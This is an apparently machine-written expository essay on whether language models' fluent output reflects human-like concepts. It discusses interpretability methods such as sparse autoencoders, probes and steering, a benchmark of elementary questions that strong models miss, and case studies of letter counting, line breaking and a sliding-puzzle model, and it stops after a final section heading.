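# Whether fluent language model output reflects human-like internal concepts

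## The question, and how a model's insides are examined

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies train these models on trillions of words and then tune them to hold conversations. The best write essays, computer programs and mathematical proofs that readers struggle to tell from a person's. Some philosophers and computer scientists take this fluency as a sign that the models have concepts, much as people do, while others think a machine could write this way without such concepts.

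The disagreement has lasted partly because a single model can provide evidence for both sides. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail at variations on the old trick question "What is heavier: a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers?" Anyone who can prove theorems can also answer the feathers question, but the same isn't true of language models. Researchers use the term "jagged performance" for success on tasks that people find hard combined with failure on tasks that people find easy.

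### Three claims and two arguments

People in this debate tend to conflate three claims. The first is that a language model's output reads as if a person had written it, the second is that there are concepts inside the model, and the third is that those concepts resemble human ones. A concept here is whatever lets a thinker treat many different instances as the same kind of thing and reason about them accordingly. Someone with the concept of weight can apply it to feathers, steel and luggage, and can work out that a kilogram of feathers balances a kilogram of steel.

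Human-like text and human-like concepts can occur separately. A phrasebook contains plenty of human text but has no concepts, and a paralysed person may have every human concept while producing no text. A machine might also have concepts quite unlike ours. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts. They add that some of these units may have no natural description in human terms.

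People who move from the text to the concepts usually have something like this in mind, which one can call the argument from fluency:

1. Over an enormous range of subjects, the model writes what a competent person might write.
2. Only a system with concepts could write like that over such a range.
3. So the model has concepts.

Those who are unimpressed tend to reason from the mistakes. This is the argument from failure:

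1. The model gets a question wrong that people with the relevant concept find trivial.
2. No system with the concept would make that mistake.
3. So the model lacks the concept.

Hardly anyone disputes the observations behind these arguments, but both arguments also rely on an inference from a model's output to what is inside it. The argument from fluency works only if good output guarantees that the model has the relevant concepts. The argument from failure works only if having the concepts guarantees good output, at least on easy questions. Suppose a model writes a lucid page about mass and weight, then gets the question about feathers wrong. If both guarantees held, the model would both have and lack the concept of weight. So at least one guarantee fails, unless "having the concept" means something different in the two arguments.

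The assumption behind the argument from failure looks doubtful when applied to people. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Tired speakers make grammatical mistakes without having lost their knowledge of grammar. Millière and Buckner note that people also accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable, yet nobody infers from this that people cannot reason. Good performance doesn't establish competence either. A model can score well because the test questions were in its training data, or because a superficial pattern happens to match the right answers.

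### Why output alone did not settle the matter

Descartes accepted a strong form of the fluency premise, holding that no machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". The best-known counterexample to the premise is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines a large team listing every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party's contributions are all sensible. The list is finite because the language has finitely many words and only so much can be typed in an hour. A very simple machine stores the list. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The questioner types C, and the machine looks up the conversations that begin with A, B, C. It can continue for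 the full hour, giving only sensible replies.

Yet the machine, which later writers named "Blockhead", has in Block's words "the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters thought of them. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, though he does not require that processing to be human. On his view, Martians who traded and argued with us would still be intelligent even if their minds worked by other mechanisms. So a system could produce human-like text without having concepts, or it could have concepts that are unlike ours.

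Not everyone accepts the example. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the evidence of the machine's stupidity lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner process. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends conversation as a test on the grounds that no memorising machine could pass it. The size of the list gives that thesis some force. A vocabulary of ten thousand words yields 10^80 strings of twenty words, and although most are nonsense, an hour of talk runs far beyond twenty words. Block could reply that he needed only a conceivable machine, since his target was a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. But the size matters for real systems, because if nothing could store the list, a machine that converses sensibly about anything must work in some other way, and one has to ask how.

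In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a language model stitches together sequences of words from its training data, following probabilities about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random. A model can do this without a complete list of conversations. The crudest method, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe it in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, is to count how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a" and continue accordingly. They think that research on the insides of models has made the stochastic parrot account hard to defend as a full account, though they grant that models contain some machinery of this sort.

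Language models are not literally Blockheads. They memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in the training data. A subtler sceptic can accept this and still hold that models interpolate, doing well on questions close to the ones in training and badly on inputs unlike them, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. Some evidence supports this view, since a trivial change of wording sometimes turns a model's correct answer into a wrong one.

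The training task does not settle the dispute either. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model does nothing except predict tokens because it learned by predicting tokens. The task does not show how the model produces its predictions, so researchers have to examine its internal workings to find out.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all the models in question share a design called the transformer. It first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. At this point the list for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or loans. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a token's list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running list the residual stream. It works like a shared notepad on which every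 component can write and from which every later component can read. If *h* is the list before a layer, the list after it is

*h* + attention(*h*) + MLP(*h* + attention(*h*))

where "attention" and "MLP" stand for the two kinds of component in the layer. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Because the components only ever add, the list at any depth equals the starting list plus the sum of everything written so far, and researchers can separate the contribution of one component from the rest.

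Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For the current token, a head computes a weight for each token up to that point, with higher weights for more relevant tokens. It then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current token's list. In a text with "water", "mud" and "fish", this can give "bank" a list that fits a riverbank. The multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, handle one token's list at a time. An MLP expands the list into a larger set of units, suppresses the units whose input is too low, and compresses what remains into an update to the list. Much of a model's recall of facts seems to depend on MLPs.

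After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It selects a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In training, an algorithm compares the probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, to make that token more probable. Developers later train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. Nobody writes concepts into the weights directly, so any concepts they contain are there because they helped the model get the answers right.

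### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A single unit of a model, or neuron, often doesn't correspond to one concept, because it may be active for several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for directions. A list of a thousand numbers picks out a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space that stands for one property or thing, such as furriness or the Golden Gate Bridge. To measure how strongly a feature is present, researchers multiply the token's list by the direction, entry by entry, and add up the products. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that models store concepts as directions as only a useful approximation, since some information in models turns out to have a more complicated shape.

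A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a model trained on most of the internet needs far more features. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents them with directions that are almost at right angles. The number of these grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but the features interfere slightly with one another. If two directions are 88 degrees apart, a feature of strength 1 along one produces a false reading of about 0.035 along the other. This does little harm while few features are active together, and a text about the Eiffel Tower seldom activates the features for quantum physics. Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to several unrelated things. It remains a hypothesis because such neurons can also arise in networks with more than enough dimensions for their features.

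To pull the features apart, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's internal lists. It rewrites each list *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a feature's direction, each *f* is that feature's strength on the token (zero or above), and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with the strengths. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, so only a few directions account for each token. People or other language models then name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

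Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that this works on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's numbers, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, roughly 65 per cent of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. So when a sparse autoencoder finds no feature for a concept, that is weak evidence that the model lacks one. Some of the features that autoencoders extract also play no part in the model's own computation, so finding a feature doesn't prove that the model uses it.

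### Probes and interventions

A researcher with a particular concept in mind, such as grammatical number, can search for it more directly. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. To test whether the model represents the subject's number, the researcher collects its internal lists for many sentences, labels each sentence's subject singular or plural, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to recover the label from the list alone. If the probe does well on new sentences, the lists contain information about the subject's number.

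But a model may not use the information its internal states carry. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish states that carry information, states that carry it in a form the system could use, and states that the system actually uses. In their example, the brain of a rat looking for food in a maze may register the texture of the walls in detail, but the texture may not affect where the rat runs. Some fields call any informative state a representation. The question of what lies behind a model's text requires a stricter definition, in which an internal representation is a state that carries information about something and that the model uses to produce its output.

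A probe can also mislead by detecting something that merely accompanies its target. Millière and Buckner describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes for truth, which did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had been trained on, so they were not detecting truth. Another problem is that a sufficiently powerful probe can compute the answer itself from other information in the list. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on the random ones, most of its accuracy comes from the probe itself.

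The remedy is intervention: change the state on purpose and see whether the output changes as predicted. If *w* is the direction that the probe found, one can delete the information along it by replacing the list *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*

and letting the model carry on from there. When researchers erased information about number, models became worse at matching verbs to subjects, so they had been relying on it. A null result is harder to read, because the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

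Interventions can also help diagnose a mistake. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads "plural", and pushing the state towards "singular" corrects the verb, the model had probably misrepresented the subject. If the probe reads "singular" all along, the error more likely arises later in the computation. The argument from failure does not allow for this second case, in which a system represents the matter correctly but still answers wrongly.

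### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The most famous of the 34 million features in the Claude 3 Sonnet study appeared to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reported that it was active on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek and other languages. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on data from text. This meets the test of sensitivity, which is that the feature is active when the bridge comes up, in whatever form.

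A feature that is sensitive to the bridge could still be a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, so Templeton and colleagues also tested specificity, meaning whether the feature is active only when the bridge comes up. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand cases in which the feature was active, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. A critic objects in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, and worries that the name gives a false sense of security. Both observations can be true, because the name fits the feature when it is strongly active. Knowing only that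 the feature is active, without knowing how strongly, is poor evidence that the model is processing anything about the bridge.

To test whether the feature affected the model's output, the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, a form of intervention known as steering. When the unaltered model was asked about its physical form, its reply was that it had none. The steered model's reply was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", followed by a description of the bridge's orange colour and cables. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, and the company's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how replies came to focus on the bridge as the feature's strength increased.

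Beckmann and Queloz, who build a theory of machine understanding partly on such results, conclude that the system uses the feature and that it is not a mere correlate. That seems right, but ten times the maximum is far outside ordinary use. The experiment shows what the feature can do to the output, but not how much it affects the output at normal strength when someone asks for directions to the bridge. A more telling test of that would be to remove the feature and check whether the model gets worse at questions about the bridge in particular.

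Steering one feature also doesn't show how features combine, so researchers look for circuits, sets of components that together carry out a procedure. One way to find them is to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Researchers replace the model's MLPs with sparse, readable features, record which ones are active on the prompt, and calculate how much each contributes to later features and to the chosen token. The graph is a hypothesis about how the model produced that token, which they can test by intervening on features in the graph. It covers only one token of one answer, and Barez and colleagues warn that such graphs may capture only part of the computation.

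### Five questions about a concept

Tests like those on the bridge feature show that a state tracks something and can affect the output, but people who have a concept can do much more with it. For concepts, five questions cover most of what the arguments from fluency and failure leave out. Others have proposed similar standards. Herrmann and Levinstein, for instance, require a belief-like state in a model to be accurate, coherent, uniform across domains and used by the model.

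1. Does an internal state track the thing across wordings? A state for the Golden Gate Bridge should be strongly active for "the orange bridge in San Francisco" as well as for the name, and much less so for the Brooklyn Bridge.

2. Does the output depend on that state? A probe cannot answer this, however accurate it is. It takes an intervention, preferably one that keeps the state within its normal range.

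3. Is the state related to other states as people relate the concepts? People connect bridges with rivers, roads and crossing. A model could track bridges perfectly well and group them with quite different things, in which case it would have a concept, though not one much like ours.

4. Does it serve every use of the concept: defining, recognising, producing and explaining? In people these abilities mostly travel together, which is why a teacher can test one and assume the others. If they come apart in a model, then "it has the concept" may be true for one use and false for the next.

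5. Does it hold on unusual inputs? The sceptic who thinks that models interpolate predicts that it will not. Familiar examples cannot decide the point, because a real grasp of the concept and a good stock of similar cases would give the same answers to them.

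## Elementary questions that strong models still miss

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is about questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. It begins by citing two of the hardest results of 2026. In September OpenAI published an AI-assisted, formally verified advance on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In one of the paper's questions, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

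The word "jagged" entered this discussion in 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment on how AI affected the productivity and quality of professional work. The frontier is the line between tasks AI can do and tasks it can't, and it is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. In July 2024 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy applied the word to the models themselves in the phrase "jagged intelligence", which others have since adopted. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, uses it for a small model that solves scrambled sliding-tile puzzles but fails on the easiest ones. Kaggle, the website that hosts the mug question and its companions, also uses it, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First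 Exam to test AI reliability*. "Jagged performance" is the more cautious term, since people observe a pattern of right and wrong answers.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released the exam on 24 November 2026. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier test of expert-level problems. The new one has 544 prompts, 316 of them with a picture, in 20 categories such as counting objects, naming colours, sorting lists, editing strings of letters and noticing that an event never took place. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question, or seed, and three variants that call for the same ability. One seed is to name the colour of the second letter of each word in a picture. Its variants are about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, the vowels in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard.

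Kelly and colleagues wrote new seed questions, each testing a single ability. A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable by people without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The researchers then made variants by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, and kept only those that some model failed. Four people tried each seed using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers kept a family, meaning a seed and its variants, only if at least three people solved the seed. An audit for ambiguous questions, faulty reference answers and similar defects removed another 115 families.

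Every question is in the exam because some model got it wrong. The results can therefore show that certain mistakes exist, but not how common they are when people ask a chatbot ordinary questions, where the error rate could be far lower. The selection affects the 18 models in the main results less than the models the researchers used to choose the questions. Sixteen of the 18 came out after the collection had ended, and the procedure did not guarantee that they would fail any of the questions.

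The researchers put each prompt to each model six times, with no access to search or to tools for running code. They report three main measures:

- pass@1 is the share of single attempts that are correct.
- family pass@4 is the chance of at least one correct answer when the model gets four attempts at each of the four prompts in a family, sixteen in all.
- family pass^4 is the chance that all sixteen answers are correct.

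If a model answered a prompt correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. Six correct answers give 1, five give 5/15 or one third, four give 1/15, and anything less gives zero. Multiplying the values for the four prompts gives the family's score. A single wrong answer among the 24 attempts at a family therefore cuts its score from 1 to one third.

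The top five models scored 96 to 98 per cent on pass@1 and 100 per cent on family pass@4. Their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, had the lowest family pass^4 score of the 18 models, at 18.6 per cent.

### Slips, hard inputs and missing concepts

Some fall from 97 per cent is unavoidable, because family pass^4 requires sixteen correct answers. A model that made mistakes at random on 3 per cent of attempts would get all sixteen right with probability 0.97^16, or about 0.61. The top five did much better, averaging 86 per cent, so their mistakes must be clustered.

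| Where a model's 3 per cent of errors fall | Expected family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| At random, on any attempt | 0.97^16 ≈ 61% |
| On certain prompts, scattered over the families, which it always gets wrong | 0.97^4 ≈ 88.5% |
| On certain whole families, which it always gets wrong | 97% |

A model that lacked the concept should produce the last of these patterns, because if it couldn't match colours to letters, it would fail on the neon sign, the whiteboard and the rest. The observed 85.8 per cent is closest to the middle row, in which particular prompts cause the failures. GPT-6.2 Astra fits that row almost exactly. On an average prompt, it had a 97.5 per cent chance of four correct answers out of four and a 2.1 per cent chance of none, so it rarely gave mixed results. Weaker models did so more often. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never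 got right, and half from prompts that it got right only some of the time.

Failing one prompt also did little to predict failure on the others in its family. For each of the 12 best models, between 61 and 85 per cent of the families with any mistake had mistakes on only one prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly all six times. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. The models answered it wrongly in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three prompts combined.

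For the best models, then, most of the gap comes from particular inputs on which they fail a task they can otherwise do. Not much of it comes from scattered slips, and very little of the gap in any model needs a missing concept to explain it. Kelly and colleagues also think that top models rarely lack the underlying capability, but they argue mainly from near-perfect scores on family pass@4, which requires only one correct answer in sixteen. A model that guessed among four options every time would pass 99 per cent of the time. Guessing is harder when the answer is a list of colours, but the sibling prompts that a model solved six times out of six are still better evidence. Even so, a shallow procedure might happen to work on three variants and fail on the fourth, and the exam can't exclude this because it tests only output.

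Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73 per cent of them to visual perception. (Gemini 4 Carbon attributed 72 per cent of the same answers to it.) The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, at 31 per cent, and miscounting objects, at 23 per cent. Some involved objects that partly hid one another, such as keys bunched on a ring. Someone who sees six keys where there are seven has misperceived the keys, but presumably still knows what seven is. The errors most relevant to concepts form a much smaller group, about 8 per cent, in which the model missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed, which is the same kind of mistake as getting the kilogram of feathers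 wrong.

People also made many mistakes. On the 315 candidate seeds, individual raters were right 80.3 per cent of the time, and a reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the rater rather than to a fault in the question. When one seed concerned an event that never happened, three of the four raters named a real treaty. Even on the 136 seeds that survived, raters scored 90.8 per cent, below the top five models, though nobody measured how people would do on all sixteen attempts. Raters did best on pictures and worst on mathematical and logical questions, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures. The argument from failure judges which questions are trivial by what people find easy. If models find different questions difficult, a mistake that would be bizarre in a person need not be as serious a sign in a model.

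### The trouble with 9.11

In 2024, language models became notorious for ranking 9.11 above 9.9. The error is now historical, but researchers studied it in some detail, and it shows how small a change can reverse an answer.

One explanation is that models often split 9.11 into the tokens "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), the model compares the final tokens and wrongly concludes that 9.11 is larger. The same comparison works for software versions and for chapters and verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9.

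Tokens can't fully explain the error, though. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) describes tests in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, had to pick the bigger of 9.8 and 9.11. The model failed every time in its official chat format but succeeded every time when the same question followed a plain "Q:". The numbers, and presumably their tokens, were identical. One pair of numbers is weak evidence that the model could order decimals all along and that the chat format interfered, since a model that always picked the first number would also have been right.

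*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that probes could recover from models' internal states which of two numbers was bigger, and by how much. But the probes became unreliable when the numbers were close, so this does not necessarily mean that the models had the right answer about 9.11 and failed to give it. Probes that estimated the size of each number separately fell to chance when the base-2 logarithm of the ratio was below 0.2, and for 9.9 and 9.11 it is about 0.12. Probes that read off the comparison directly generally did better, but they too got worse as the numbers got closer.

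Irrelevant associations may also have contributed. In October 2024 Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released descriptions of every neuron in the same Llama model, for a tool that shows which neurons are active on a prompt. A commenter on *introducing transluce a letter from the founders*, an announcement from the research group behind the tool, reported asking Llama how many rs there are in "berry" and getting the answer zero. The active neurons included groups related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the commenter suppressed those neurons, the answer changed to two, and the commenter likened this to how one could fix the mistake about 9.8 and 9.11. This is a single anecdote, and someone who suppresses one group of neurons after another may get the right answer by luck. Still, it suggests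 how a model could fail at a question about letters for reasons unrelated to counting.

### Counting the letters in a word

Researchers understand letter counting better than any other elementary failure. The best-known example is counting the r's in "strawberry", which has three. A person can count them by looking at the word, but a language model receives only tokens. If its vocabulary splits the word into "straw" and "berry", its input is two code numbers, which don't encode that the first token contains one r and the second contains two.

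This makes the task awkward but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens, here 1 + 2. Since a vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store a count of each letter for every token and add up the counts for the tokens in a word. It would have to learn how its tokens are spelled from text that never gives it their letters directly.

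*Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) reports that embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network, contain a surprising amount of information about spelling. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) describes probes that predicted whether a token contained a given letter. The probes did best on GPT-J, scoring 93.7 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed letters and false alarms. They tested only whether a letter was present, not how many times it appeared or where.

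Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested the harder task of recovering the letter at each position. They gave four models of about seven billion weights a few examples of spelling and then a new token to spell. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94 per cent of tokens entirely correctly, but Amber spelled only 59 per cent correctly. Yet when the researchers applied probes to the embeddings, the first letter was fairly easy to recover in three of the four models, and later letters were steadily harder. The later letters were easy to recover only from higher layers, and in LLaMA3-8B accuracy jumped shortly before the halfway point. These models seem to reconstruct much of a token's spelling as they write it out, which they have no opportunity to do if they must immediately say how many r's a word contains.

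*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with one, two and three equally common as correct answers. Accuracy was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost regardless of the word. But probes of the models' internal activations at the last token of the word recovered the right count more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers, including for words not used to train the probes and for prompts the model got wrong. In one Qwen model, the probes did less well at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, and the last two layers then shifted probability away from the correct count. Models with up to nine billion weights behaved the same way.

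Datta and colleagues conclude that the models frequently compute the correct answer and then suppress it. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this. They trained a separate probe for each letter on thousands of words, and testing the probes on new words doesn't rule out that the probes themselves compute the count. They also measured the suppression on prompts that the models got wrong, where the wrong answer had to outrank the correct one by the last layer. The safer conclusion is that information about the count is present in the models but has little effect on the output. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a related task, describing the failure as one of routing. If an internal representation is a state that the model uses, these small models may have the information without properly representing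 the count.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the leading chatbots correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" but could still get slight variations wrong, such as an extra r or a made-up word. It also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question specifically, which may explain the correct answers and makes other words a better test of whether a model can count letters.

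A more general remedy is for the model to spell the word out before it answers. The separate letters then become part of its input, so it no longer has to recover them from a token. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reproduces the reasoning of a model that does this with the misspelling "strawberrry". The model lists the letters, finds r's at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10, and correctly counts four, although it also wrongly states that the normal spelling has two.

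Results from Humanity's First Exam suggest that the best models of late 2026 still rely on writing out steps. On mathematical and algorithmic questions, which include reversing and editing strings, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 per cent on family pass^4 at its highest reasoning setting and 57.2 per cent at a low one. On picture questions, where writing out steps helps less, the difference was 6.5 points. Needing to write out steps does not prove that a model lacks a concept, since many people who understand long division can't do it in their heads.

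### Counting the characters in a line

Language models can learn to count characters even though they read text as tokens. They need to do this to continue text with a fixed line width, which is common in source code, old emails and court rulings. The model has to start a new line whenever the next word won't fit, so it needs the number of characters in the current line, which its input never states. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. The model adapted to every width tested, from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line it predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

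One of their examples has lines of at most 50 characters. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long, and the next word should be "aluminum". With the space before it, that would make 51, so the model should break the line. If the element were tin, the line would come to 46 characters and the word would fit. The model reaches its decision in stages:

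1. The embedding of each token carries information about the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a running count for the line.
2. The model makes a similar count of the characters between earlier line breaks, which gives it the width of the text.
3. Other attention heads compare the current count with the width and estimate how many characters remain.
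4. Near the end of the network, the model combines this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word is too long, a line break becomes the likeliest next token.

Claude 3.5 Haiku stores these counts along a curve that winds through about six dimensions, with each count near its neighbours. The study's title refers to this curve, which is a compromise between two simpler designs. If the model used a single direction, with longer lines further along, either the numbers for a 150-character line would be enormous or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. Giving every count its own direction would take up 150 dimensions. Ten features mark out stretches of the curve, with one active from roughly 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. The curve also makes the comparison in the third stage easy. An attention head can rotate the curve for the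 current count against the curve for the line width, so that the two match when the count is slightly below the width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break, which signals that the end of the line is near. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a finer estimate than any one could alone.

Gurnee and colleagues intervened on these states and confirmed that the model uses them. When they deleted the part of the internal state that holds the count, the model's predictions of line breaks got much worse, while its other predictions barely changed. When they replaced the count in the aluminium example with the average state for a different count, the model's decision about the line break changed to match the new count. The replacement states came from ordinary text, so this is better evidence of how the model normally works than turning a feature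 up to ten times its maximum.

A model that can break lines at the right length may still fail to count the r's in a word, partly because the line task requires only the length of each token and not its letters. The line task also tolerates larger errors. Probes after the early layers misjudged the count by about five characters, which does no harm in the middle of a line, whereas a count of r's that is off by one is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues instead emphasize that line breaking is a natural task for a language model. Training data contains many line breaks, each of which rewards a model that has kept count, whereas sentences that state how many r's a word contains are much rarer.

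The counting mechanism can itself be misled. In files that record changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a point where it can make sense to restart the count, and some of the counting heads attend to them. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the length of the line. The heads that normally look back to the previous line break now attended partly to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Of 180 pairs of characters tested, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly ones used in code or as separators. The same kind of insertion also disrupted the model's answers when it had to say which of two pieces of text was shorter, so the counting seems to serve explicit comparisons as well as line breaks.

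## A puzzle solver that fails on the easiest boards

The contrast between breaking lines and counting letters suggests that a model's success may depend more on how often training rewards a task than on how hard the task looks. Outsiders can seldom check this on a commercial model, because companies rarely publish their training data. Bhatia avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on data generated for the study.

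### Puzzles written as sentences

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four tray with fifteen numbered tiles and one gap. Each move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the aim is to put the tiles in order. Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence in a language of 17 tokens, one for each tile, one for the gap, and a full stop. The first 16 tokens list the starting board, square by square. Each token after that names the tile that slides, and the full stop marks the puzzle as solved.

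A "teacher" algorithm solved a million random starting boards, and a GPT, the kind of transformer behind ChatGPT, learned to predict the next token of these solutions without being given the rules. Before training, most of its moves were physically impossible. Afterwards, Bhatia tested it on 3,000 random boards that were not in the training data. It reproduced the teacher's moves exactly on 2,996, solved two more by a different route and failed on two.

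Memorisation can't explain this. The puzzle has 16!/2 (about 10.5 trillion) possible arrangements, and the training set contained about one in ten million of them. Each sentence gives the board only once, in its first 16 tokens, and one test solution ran to 88 moves. To keep choosing the right tile for that long, the network must track much of the changing position in some form.

Bhatia then gave the network a board one move from the solution. The network made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. The same thing happened with a board that was already solved, where the right response was a full stop. The network gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 per cent.

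### What is easy for a network

A random board is nearly always well scrambled, just as a shuffled deck of cards is nearly always out of order. Only about one board in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution, so there is a roughly 70 per cent chance that none of the million training games started from such a board. The three easiest boards are the solved board and the two that are one move away from it. The chance that at least one of the training games started from any of these three is about one in 3.5 million.

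The network's accuracy follows these numbers: it is close to perfect at distances where training examples were plentiful, and much lower for boards closer to the solution. Bhatia remarks that human learners show the opposite pattern. People find a board easier when it takes fewer steps, because they have to plan each step and could get it wrong, whereas the network does better on boards that resemble the common ones in training. An 88-move solution consists of 88 predictions of a familiar kind, but a board one move from the solution is unlike any in the training data.

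Large general-purpose models have had the opposite problem. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four of them on the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three version with only 181,440 solvable boards, without letting them run code. Corrective feedback helped some models under some prompts, but many successful runs were long. Those models are now dated, but they were trained on far more data than Bhatia's network, which suggests that the network's skill came from a million worked solutions to one puzzle and not from a general ability to plan.

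### Whether it has the concept of a solved board

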